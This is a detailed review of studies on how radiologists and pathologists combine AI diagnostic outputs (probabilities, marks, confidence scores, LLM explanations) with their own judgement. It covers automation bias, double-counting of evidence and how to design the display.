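Before starting, the readers saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its output. They also had to pass a quiz, which included a question on what a probability of 80% means. Poor understanding of the display is therefore unlikely to explain the results. Distrust is also unlikely to explain them, since only 16% of readers said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate. Some readers could earn a $120 bonus for accurate answers, but the bonus made no significant difference to their accuracy.

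Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in three versions:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

In the first version, readers could not remember a patient from an earlier reading. The other two versions show how a reader's opinion of the same patient changes when the AI's probability appears.

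The five chest radiologists who set the reference standard worked at Mount Sinai in New York and saw the X-rays and histories but not the AI's output. A disease counted as present if their probability estimates averaged above 50%.

### No gain on average

The main analysis covers two categories: airspace opacity, which means cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI's AUC on these was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the readers, so most readers would have agreed with the panel more closely by copying the AI. A statistical model that combined the AI's probabilities with the readers' unaided ones reached 0.88, which shows that the readers' probabilities contained information missing from the AI's.

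Agarwal and colleagues measured a reader's error as the distance between the reader's probability and the panel's verdict, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. A reader who gives a 30% probability to a disease the panel judged present has an error of 0.7. The average error with the X-ray alone was 0.226. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. Adding the AI's probabilities raised it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004.

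That corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about −0.005 to 0.011. Even at the favourable end, the AI would have reduced the average error by only about 2%, so the experiment makes a large average benefit unlikely.

The readers took the AI's output into account. Their probabilities differed from the AI's by 0.212 on average when they couldn't see its output, and by almost a fifth less when they could. They also spent about 4% longer on each patient when they saw it.

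The average effect is close to zero because gains on some patients offset losses on others. Readers' errors fell when the AI gave a disease a probability below 20%, but rose when the probability was in the middle of the range, where readers also made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Errors also fell for probabilities between 60% and 80%, but that could be due to chance, and there were too few patients above 80% to tell. The evidence that confident predictions help therefore comes from cases where the AI predicted that a disease was absent. The experiment provides little evidence about confident predictions that a disease is present, which matter more in cancer detection.

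The AI also helped readers who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a disease was absent. Some of this harm may be a statistical artefact. A reader who gives a healthy patient a probability near 0% has almost no room to improve, so any higher estimate on another reading looks like harm from the AI. Grouping patients by the AI's probability avoids this problem, because the AI's output does not vary between readings.

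Readers diagnosed worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, which suggests that they were combining it with their own judgement incorrectly. An ideal reader would not do worse, on average, from seeing an uncertain probability.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A reader looks at one patient's X-ray and estimates a 70% probability of disease, and the AI also gives 70%. The probability the reader should settle on depends on whether the reader and the AI are relying on the same evidence.

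The odds before the test are 1, and a probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. If the reader and the AI noticed different, independent signs of disease, Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihood ratios:

1 × 2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 5.44,

which is a probability of about 84%. If they both reacted to the same shadow in the same way, the AI's result adds nothing and the probability stays at 70%. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. The reader and the AI are looking at the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps, but a probability on the screen does not show by how much.

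Agarwal and colleagues describe how readers update their opinions with this equation:

log(reader's odds with AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's result) + *d* × log(reader's odds without AI).

For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the likelihood ratio measures only what the AI adds to what the reader already knows. Real readers can depart from this in two ways. They can show automation neglect, where *b* is smaller than *d*. They can also show what Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, where they treat the AI's result as entirely separate evidence and so use a likelihood ratio that ignores its overlap with what they already know.

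The weights were estimated from the two versions of the experiment in which readers saw the same patients with and without the AI. The best-fitting model included both errors, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. In the example above, a reader with these weights would settle on about 72%, which is much too low if the evidence is independent but nearly right if it is fully shared. When the evidence is shared, the two errors partly cancel because the reader counts it twice but gives it little weight the second time.

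In other cases, the reader moves in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an airspace opacity, which is close to the rate in the experiment. A reader notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, it is on its own evidence for the disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. A reader who treats it as separate evidence, with the estimated weights, goes up to about 47%, even though the AI's probability is lower than the reader's. If the AI's 30% already fully reflected the shadow and everything else the reader saw, the right answer would be 30%.

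In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised readers' own probabilities on average, although an ideal reader would have lowered theirs.

Automation neglect could not have caused this harm by itself. A reader who interprets the AI's evidence correctly but gives it too little weight adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If that changes their decision, the new decision is the one an ideal reader would make. The AI's probability can make a decision worse only if the reader adjusts too far or in the wrong direction.

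Agarwal and colleagues checked this by sorting the readings according to what would happen if a reader treated the AI as separate evidence:

| Effect of treating the AI as separate evidence | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the reader the right way, but no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Pushes the reader the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
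| Pushes the reader the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

*Calculated from the readers' answers with and without the AI, as reported by Agarwal and colleagues.*

The gains and losses almost cancel when weighted by their shares, which matches the overall result. Readers did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. This does not fit an explanation that Agarwal and colleagues also considered, that readers might raise their probabilities but never lower them, for fear of being liable for a missed disease.

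The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence that readers underweight the AI. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the readers' unaided probabilities for poor calibration, the model with double counting still fitted best, but the two weights became nearly equal (0.60 and 0.64). They also had not preregistered this part of the analysis. The experiment cannot distinguish faulty reasoning from correct reasoning based on a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Readers with a mistaken idea of the AI need training in what it responds to, whereas readers who reason badly need practice in combining probabilities.

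### Cases the AI or the radiologist should decide alone

If readers combine the evidence badly, it may be better for some of them not to see the AI's result. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which of three arrangements was best for each value of the AI's probability: the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides with the AI's help. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, about what they had paid, and varied the cost of a missed disease.

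The researchers used readers' follow-up decisions to estimate how bad they considered a false alarm compared with a missed disease. The typical reader treated a false alarm as about half as bad. By the decision rule given earlier, that reader should recommend follow-up when the probability of disease exceeds about a third.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed disease costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, most of them without seeing the AI's result. The arrangement with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 per case compared with having a radiologist read every case alone.

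The result would be very different if readers combined the evidence correctly. Even if a missed disease cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would not change the decision. Radiologists would read the rest with the AI's help. The argument for keeping radiologists and the AI separate therefore depends on how readers currently use the AI, and better training or a better display could weaken it.

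The calculation also treats each disease separately, which is hard to do in practice. A chest X-ray may need checking for several conditions, and if a radiologist has to open it to look for a broken rib, letting the AI decide about the lungs saves much less than $10. The calculation doesn't account for radiologists changing their behaviour once they know that the AI has taken the easy cases.

### Which radiologists gained

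Even if the average effect is zero, some radiologists could still reliably benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for such a group among 140 of the participants. Their study examines data from the same experiment more closely, so it does not independently confirm the results.

Errors are on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over 15 findings. Without AI, the readers' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. After allowing for chance variation, the half of the readers who responded best to the AI improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

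Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from the AI, whether tested separately or together. They also found no clear sign that radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more from it. Those who were better without the AI generally remained better with it.

Yu and colleagues found no significant link between readers' skill and their improvement when they measured the two on different patients. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong link between low skill and large gains. The same-patient analysis is misleading because readers who do badly on a set of X-rays have usually had some bad luck as well, so they tend to do better the next time, with or without AI. Other studies that report the largest gains among the weakest readers may have the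 same flaw if they measured skill and improvement on the same cases.

The accuracy of the AI's output mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's average, the readers' errors fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors rose by 16.8, although this figure comes from only 371 readings. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates. Errors rose by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but fell by 2.7 when it was 20 to 40 points too low. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from these figures, because the AI's probability is also related to how likely the disease is and to what the reader already thinks.

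A radiologist's career history therefore gives a hospital little basis for deciding whether to show them the AI's output. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist on representative cases first. The typical gain or loss is less than a point, so such a test would need many cases to separate a real effect from luck. How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may be a more promising predictor. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which those who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the AI.

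### The result depends on who defines the right answer

Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other reference standards. In some, they took the right answer for each patient from the other participants who had read the X-ray without AI, rather than from the Mount Sinai panel.

| Reference standard | Share of readers the AI outperformed | Change in readers' error with AI |
|---|---|---|
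| Panel's average above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.003 |
| Panel's average above 30% | 78% | −0.001 |
| Panel's average, with no cut-off | not applicable | −0.006 |
| Only cases where the panel was clear | 61% | +0.007 |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | +0.008 |
| Other participants, X-ray alone | 48% | +0.019 |

*Effect of adding the AI's probabilities to the X-ray alone, from Agarwal and colleagues. The standard errors are 0.003 to 0.004.*

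The AI's effect ranges from a slight benefit to clear harm, depending on which standard is used to score the same readers' answers. The standard also determines whether the AI outperforms most radiologists or fewer than half. The average benefit isn't large under any standard, so the main conclusion holds, but a study that used only one could have reported a small improvement or a significant deterioration.

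The harm in the last row comes partly from the choice of reference standard. When people working without AI set the standard, readers who move towards the AI's answer tend to move away from the standard, even if the AI is right. If the people setting the standard have seen the AI's output, readers who follow the AI will instead seem to improve. The benefit that Baltay and colleagues measured in their knee X-ray experiment, which had 51 students as readers, also depends on the reference standard.

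The Mount Sinai panel avoids both problems because its members did not see the AI's output and were not participants. But they are still radiologists reading X-rays and may miss the same things as other radiologists. Biopsy or follow-up, where possible, is a more independent check.

### Does displayed certainty change the reader's own confidence?

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, found that clinicians did better when the AI showed a probability for each possible diagnosis than when it showed similar images with known diagnoses. The least experienced clinicians gained most from good AI support, unlike in the chest X-ray experiment. The study shows that the form of the output matters, but it did not compare showing a diagnosis with and without its probability.

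Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, came closer to testing the effect of showing the AI's certainty. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles in three phases. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis, the AI's certainty, and an explanation that named the suspicious features and outlined them on the image.

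Seeing the AI's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the AI's explanation and certainty brought it to 73.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. But these additions raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%. The clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When it was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although that increase could also be due to chance.

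If clinicians use the AI's displayed certainty, they should be more confident when it is certain than when it is not. In the third phase, which displayed the certainty, their average confidence score was 7.82 when the AI was certain and 7.69 when it was uncertain, a gap of 0.13. In the second phase, which did not display it, the gap was 0.07, perhaps because some images are harder for both people and software. Displaying the certainty may therefore have widened the gap by about 0.06.

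Chanda and colleagues found the gap statistically significant in the third phase and not in the second, but showing that the display caused the difference would require testing the change between the phases. Clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions was almost the same whether the AI was certain or not, at 6.95 and 6.96. They seem to have made little use of the displayed certainty, though how much they should have used it depends on how much more often the AI was right when it was certain. The explanations appeared at the same time as the certainty, so the experiment also cannot separate their effects.

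Residents' confidence changed more often than their diagnoses in a mammography study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru et al., 2026). Ten radiology residents assessed 223 breasts, first without AI and then, four weeks later, with it. They used BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, on which 1 means normal and 5 means highly suspicious for cancer. The AI marked suspicious regions and rated the level of suspicion as none, low, medium or high, but did not give a probability.

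In the second session, the residents changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their stated confidence in 19.2%. They changed at least one of the two in 24.3%, so in about 15% of readings they changed only their confidence. Confidence rose more often than it fell. A study that recorded only the diagnosis would have missed these changes in confidence, which could still affect whether a resident asks a senior colleague to look at the case.

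The residents also identified 82.3% of the breasts that two experts had placed in category 4 or 5, up from 72.0%. But no group read the mammograms a second time without the AI, so some residents may have found more only because they looked twice or had four more weeks of training. The residents also saw their earlier answers in the second session, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds. The true effect of the AI could therefore be larger or smaller than the figures suggest.

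The residents had to give a reason for each change. They could say that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, that they trusted it over their first judgement, or that the reason was something else or unclear. There was no separate option for noticing something without the AI's help, so the answers don't show how many changes came from rereading alone. Cîrlig and colleagues say that their design cannot isolate the effect of the AI from that of a repeat reading.

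### Very few experiments isolate the score

Randomised studies in diagnostic imaging very rarely compare the same AI finding with and without its score, and none of the studies in this section does. Agarwal and colleagues compared showing probabilities with showing no AI output. Their result therefore combines the effect of the number with the effect of drawing attention to certain diseases, and one could have helped while the other harmed. Chanda and colleagues added certainty and explanations at the same time, and the residents' mammography software showed no probability.

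A randomised comparison would have to analyse cases where the AI was confident separately from cases where it was not, because the chest X-ray experiment shows that an average can hide opposite effects. This would require a large study, since even with 41,920 assessments, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the AI's average effect only to within about 0.008. Adding a score to an AI result that readers already see would probably have a smaller effect than adding the AI itself, and so be even harder to detect.

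## What happens when the AI is wrong?

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists give an AI's probabilities too little weight. Yet in other experiments, readers gave up correct diagnoses after seeing a wrong AI result. Those experiments focused on cases where the AI was wrong, and such cases have little effect on an average over all patients.

### Wrong suggestions without a probability

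In the 2023 Cologne experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with sham BI-RADS suggestions, 12 of which were wrong. The display included a heatmap that readers could turn off, according to the RSNA press release, but it did not show a probability.

| Readers | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
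| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Share of mammograms that readers put in the correct BI-RADS category, from Dratsch and colleagues.*

The average inexperienced reader correctly rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, and the average very experienced reader correctly rated five or six.

The gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. The experiment cannot separate them because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. If the two groups of mammograms were equally difficult, the suggestion determined whether the rating was correct in roughly 60% of cases for inexperienced readers and 37% for very experienced ones.

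A rating also counted as wrong unless it matched the correct category exactly. Some of these errors might not have changed a woman's care, since categories 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy.

Inexperienced readers were particularly likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias for these suggestions, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

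### Missed cancers and false alarms in mammography

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial tool from Lunit that displays scores and outlines suspicious regions scoring at least 10 out of 100. They belong to Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, which published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026.

Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again with AI six weeks later. Cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms for 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

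For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone, but only five or six with the AI. Although the AI wrongly flagged 14 healthy women, the readers' median specificity for these women rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader correctly cleared about three of them alone and five or six with the AI.

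When the AI had missed the cancer, readers' eyes paused slightly less often, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), an interview-style report, quotes the researchers as attributing the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But the change is only about 6%, and readers may also have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Training readers to search more thoroughly would help with reduced search effort, but not with cancers they saw and dismissed.

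The average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds on false alarms, according to the researchers' own abstract. AuntMinnie links this change to the missed cancers instead.

Correctly placed AI marks can usefully direct radiologists' attention. Hall (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of Transpara in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With the AI, they looked longer at lesions and their AUC was 4% higher, but their sensitivity and specificity did not differ.

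#### Why false alarms might have made readers more accurate

Low scores could explain why specificity rose. AuntMinnie reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software outlined a region in each breast. It scored the left one 35 out of 100 in each of two views and the right one 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. Readers who were worried about a region may have taken a score of 35 as a sign that it was probably harmless, much as advocates of the scores hope they will.

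But the readers may have been worried about a different part of the breast from the one the AI outlined. They could have changed their minds because the AI left the area that worried them unmarked, and paid little attention to the score. The same reasoning would lead them to dismiss a cancer the AI missed. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing all readers the same outlines but only some of them the scores.

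The order of the two rounds leaves a third explanation open. Every reader worked without AI first, and they may have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. That alone would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. It is plausible because in the first round they recalled most of the healthy women with false alarms, far more than they would in ordinary screening. Greater reluctance should also have lowered their sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, so a comparison with those cancers would help to test this explanation. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have addressed the problem better.

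Less experienced readers seem to find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks had a large effect on inexperienced readers and none on very experienced ones. Moderately experienced readers fell in between, calling 18 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI and 14 with it. Together with the Cologne results on suggestions that were too high, this suggests that experience protects readers better against false alarms than against missed findings. However, the studies used different images and tools, and none directly compared the two kinds of error across experience levels in a working product.

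### An unmarked cancer has no score to question

A reader who doubts a region the software has outlined can check its confidence score, but a cancer the software misses has no outline and therefore no score.

In ordinary screening, it is usually reasonable to find a missing outline reassuring. Suppose the software marks 90% of women with cancer and leaves 80% of healthy women unmarked. The likelihood ratio of an unmarked mammogram is then

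0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8.

With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, only about one unmarked mammogram in 1,300 would contain a cancer.

In the Nottingham test set, by contrast, 14 of the 20 unmarked mammograms contained a cancer, if none of the 14 missed cancers had an outline elsewhere on the image. Readers who treated a missing outline as they should in a clinic were bound to do badly. The result is good evidence that readers respond to missing outlines, but it does not show that they rely on them too much in practice.

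Taib and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for AI marks with missed cancers in mind, because readers can dismiss false alarms. AuntMinnie reports that they also advise against adding more marks, because the median reading time was 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for cases with none. These aims conflict for any given algorithm. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 would reveal some missed cancers but also outline more healthy tissue. Some of the extra reading time may have come from the cases themselves, since images with several suspicious areas probably take longer to read even without AI.

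If the software showed a score for the whole examination even when it was low, radiologists could tell a region just below the threshold from one that scored 0. The score would not help with a cancer that the software rates close to 0. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases. Hall quotes her explanation that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good tool may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

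### Wrong answers with a score beside them

Readers sometimes follow the AI's mistakes even when it displays a low confidence score. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to examine 115 slides of larynx tissue, once with AI and once without. The order of the two readings was random, and they were at least two weeks apart. The pathologists classified each slide as normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that may become cancer), or invasive carcinoma (cancer).

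The AI displayed its diagnosis, a confidence percentage, a label of "high" or "low" confidence, and a heatmap. The percentage was the difference between the two highest probabilities the AI assigned, not the chance that the diagnosis was right. If the AI gave carcinoma 55% and high-grade dysplasia 40%, it would display 15%.

The AI missed six of the 39 carcinomas, each time with low confidence. Each of the eight pathologists reviewed all six with the AI's wrong diagnosis, and they missed the carcinoma in 19 of the 48 readings. The same pathologist identified the carcinoma when working without AI in only five of those 19 cases. In the other 14, the AI failed to help but probably did not cause the error. The AI may not have caused some of the five either, because pathologists sometimes give different answers when they read the same slide twice.

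Overall, the AI raised pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma from 82.7% to 88.8%, reducing missed diagnoses from about 54 to 35. But in 15 of those 35 misses, the AI had correctly identified a carcinoma, 12 times with high confidence, and the pathologist called it high-grade dysplasia instead. The same group of pathologists followed some of the AI's low-confidence errors and rejected some of its high-confidence correct answers. A warning that made them more suspicious of the AI could prevent them from following its errors but lead them to reject more of its correct answers.

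Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists did not take the confidence score into account. Two of them, one recently qualified and one who did not specialise in the head and neck, accepted AI diagnoses of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue for slides that contained carcinoma. These errors fit the conclusion, but the two pathologists may have noticed the low score and still trusted the AI more than themselves. The slides were difficult, as some had crushed tissue or misleading cuts and one had carcinoma hidden beneath a normal surface.

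When the AI had high confidence, pathologists' agreement with the expert diagnosis rose from 0.731 without AI to 0.809 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the AI had low confidence, agreement barely changed, from 0.522 to 0.533. Pathologists could have produced this pattern by using the score well, but it would also appear if they ignored the score and the AI was more accurate when it was confident. The study would have needed a group that saw the AI's diagnoses without scores to distinguish between these explanations.

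In a survey, Wang and colleagues also showed five medical experts nine microscope images of blood cells, each with the AI's classification and an uncertainty score. Three classifications were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the AI in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong classifications (40%).

The researchers take this as evidence that an uncertainty score is not enough to prevent overreliance. But half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty, so an expert who followed the score would have agreed with them. These low-uncertainty cases account for 15 of the 30 responses, and the published total of 12 agreements does not separate them from the other 15. All 12 agreements could have come from experts who used the score as intended and were misled by it, or most could have come from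 experts who ignored a high uncertainty score. The survey also had no group without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores reduced agreement with wrong answers.

The experts then saw which parts of the image had made the AI uncertain. On four occasions when the AI was wrong but had low uncertainty, this made an expert more confident in the wrong answer. Each time, the expert said the highlighted areas matched their own doubts. The experts apparently found the AI's conclusion more believable because it was uncertain about the same features they were.

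### Persuasive explanations from language models

A language model can also explain its suggestion in words, which gives the reader another way to judge it. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied this with ten readers and 100 chest cases, including X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the results, which appeared in *Radiology* in August 2026.

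The researchers gave GPT-5 clinical information and a radiologist's written description of the images, and it was right in 76% of cases. They gave the older GPT-4o the clinical information and the images themselves, and it was right in 27%. Because both the model and its input changed, the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the written descriptions.

Song's team reported its results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome double, so a 50% chance becomes 67%.

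| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Reader handles the suggestion well | 3.82 |
| Greater reader expertise | Reader handles the suggestion well | 2.06 |
| Better explanation | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better explanation | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Greater reader expertise | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| Greater reader confidence | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

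*Results from Song and colleagues, as reported by AuntMinnie.*

The figure for model confidence would support displaying it only if readers saw it. AuntMinnie does not state how the researchers measured model confidence or whether they showed it to readers. RT Medical describes it as the confidence that the model expresses, which suggests that the model rated its own answers. If readers did not see the rating, disclosing it cannot explain the association. It could arise because the model was more often right when it was confident, and readers find it easier to handle correct suggestions well. The odds ratios are also hard to compare because each depends on the units used to measure its factor.

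The results on explanations are more relevant to how readers respond to a wrong answer. In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking chest wall tumour for a synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection and gave an excellent explanation. Three of five readers had been wrong beforehand, but all five then chose the correct diagnosis.

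A good explanation therefore made readers more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right. This supports the concern about fluent prose in *Augmentation or erosion?*, though Song's team rated the explanations' quality and did not test fluency separately. The team also did not randomly assign better or worse explanations to the same case, so other differences between cases may explain some of the association. For example, a wrong diagnosis that fits the image well is easier to justify and would probably tempt readers even without an explanation.

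Greater expertise made readers less likely to accept wrong suggestions. If an average reader had a 50% chance of accepting one, an odds ratio of 0.54 would reduce it to 35%. Model confidence was also less strongly associated with good decisions among experts, perhaps because they relied more on their own knowledge.

### How readers can underweight the AI and still follow its mistakes

These errors are consistent with the finding that radiologists give the AI too little weight on average. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight and still be misled by it in the same case, because a small change of opinion is enough to change the decision when the radiologist's initial assessment is near the decision threshold.

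Suppose recall is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 10%, and a reader who notices a faint shadow on a mammogram estimates the chance at 12%. The software has not marked the shadow, and the absence of a mark has a likelihood ratio of 1/8, as in the earlier example. If this evidence is independent of what the reader saw, an ideal reader would lower the estimate to about 1.7%. A reader with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would lower it only to about 9%. That reader gives the AI far too little weight but still decides against recall. If the woman has cancer, a study of AI errors would count the decision as automation bias.

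Even an ideal reader would sometimes make an error by following a reliable tool, so a wrong decision after wrong advice does not prove that the reader relied on the AI too much. To find out whether readers over-rely on the AI, researchers also have to count the cases where readers rejected correct advice.

In the main set of 40 mammograms in the Cologne study, 28 of the sham AI's suggestions were correct, so a reader who copied all of them would have been right 70% of the time. If the accuracy figures in the table apply to this set, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time overall, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The first two groups would have done better by always following the AI. Their main difficulty was telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Making them follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, would probably have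 lowered their accuracy.

#### Rare cases and artificial error rates

Experiments on AI errors also include far more errors than a clinic would see. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that an AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, or 4% of those in its test set. If AI missed 4% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity for those cancers fell by 32 percentage points as it did in Nottingham, overall sensitivity would fall by about 1.3 points. A modest improvement in sensitivity for the other 96% could outweigh that loss.

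The cancers that AI misses may also be difficult for people. If a reader would have missed a cancer anyway, the AI did not cause the miss. The median error rate among human readers for those 13 lesions was 62.6%, whereas the Nottingham readers, working alone, missed 29% of the cancers that their AI had missed. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because locating a lesion is harder than deciding that a woman needs more tests.

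Studies of the same kind of tool can reach opposite conclusions partly because they choose different cases. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the Nottingham study, the same journal published one in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He attributes the difference in results to the human reader, but the same readers could produce both results if one study looked mainly at the AI's mistakes and the other at its performance over all cases.

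Readers may also be more cautious with an AI that is often wrong. Imaging Technology News (2023) describes a chest X-ray study in which readers changed their decisions more often with a high-accuracy AI than with a low-accuracy one, although they did not know that there were two. They may have noticed how often each tool was wrong, or they may have found the correct results more convincing when they checked the image. If they were responding to the error rate, readers using a very accurate product could accept a larger share of its errors than they did in these experiments, even if it made fewer errors in total.

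#### Moving part of the way towards a wrong answer

Studies also differ in whether they count it as automation bias when a reader moves only part of the way towards the AI's wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts only responses that match the AI's wrong suggestion. To score accuracy, the researchers grouped BI-RADS categories 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as intermediate, and 4 and 5 as malignant. If a trainee would have chosen category 2 but chooses 3 because the AI wrongly suggests 4, the AI has caused an error that this study does not count as automation bias. The Cologne experiment would count the same response as an incorrect rating.

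In the pathology study, the AI classed a slide of carcinoma as low-grade dysplasia, and a head and neck specialist who reviewed the slide chose high-grade dysplasia. The specialist rejected the AI's diagnosis, but it may still have influenced them to choose a less severe diagnosis than carcinoma.

AI output may change a reader's confidence without changing their answer. In the mammography study by Cîrlig and colleagues, residents who changed their confidence but not their BI-RADS category did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Most experiments on AI errors count only changed answers, but Agarwal and colleagues recorded probabilities, which captured small changes in every case.

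## Which ways of showing the output reduce errors?

The makers of an AI tool and the hospitals that use it can choose how and when its results appear. A good display would help readers catch more of the tool's mistakes without making them reject more of its correct results. Most experiments on this question are small, and several changed more than one thing at a time.

### Numbers, categories and lists

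A probability carries the most information, but the reader has to combine it with what the image shows. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did this badly when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. A category is easier to act on, but it hides differences between the patients in it. Suppose a tool puts two women in an "uncertain" category, one with a 3% probability of cancer and the other with 8%. On each mammogram, the reader notices an independent sign that doubles the odds of cancer. The probabilities rise to about 6% and 15%, so with a recall threshold of 10%, only the second woman should come back for more tests, but a reader who sees only the category can't tell which woman that is.

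Words such as "likely" also mean different probabilities to different readers. Conformal prediction produces a list of possible diagnoses, so a reader who sees "pneumonia or heart failure" has a reason to check for both. Breast screening has only two possible answers, so the list would contain "cancer", "healthy" or both.

In December 2026, researchers presented a display with a similar structure at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes its three zones: a rule-in zone for reliable positive results, a rule-out zone for reliable negative ones, and an uncertain zone, where the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

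| | Without AI | Standard AI | Three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

*Results of the three-zone study, as reported by Hall. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.*

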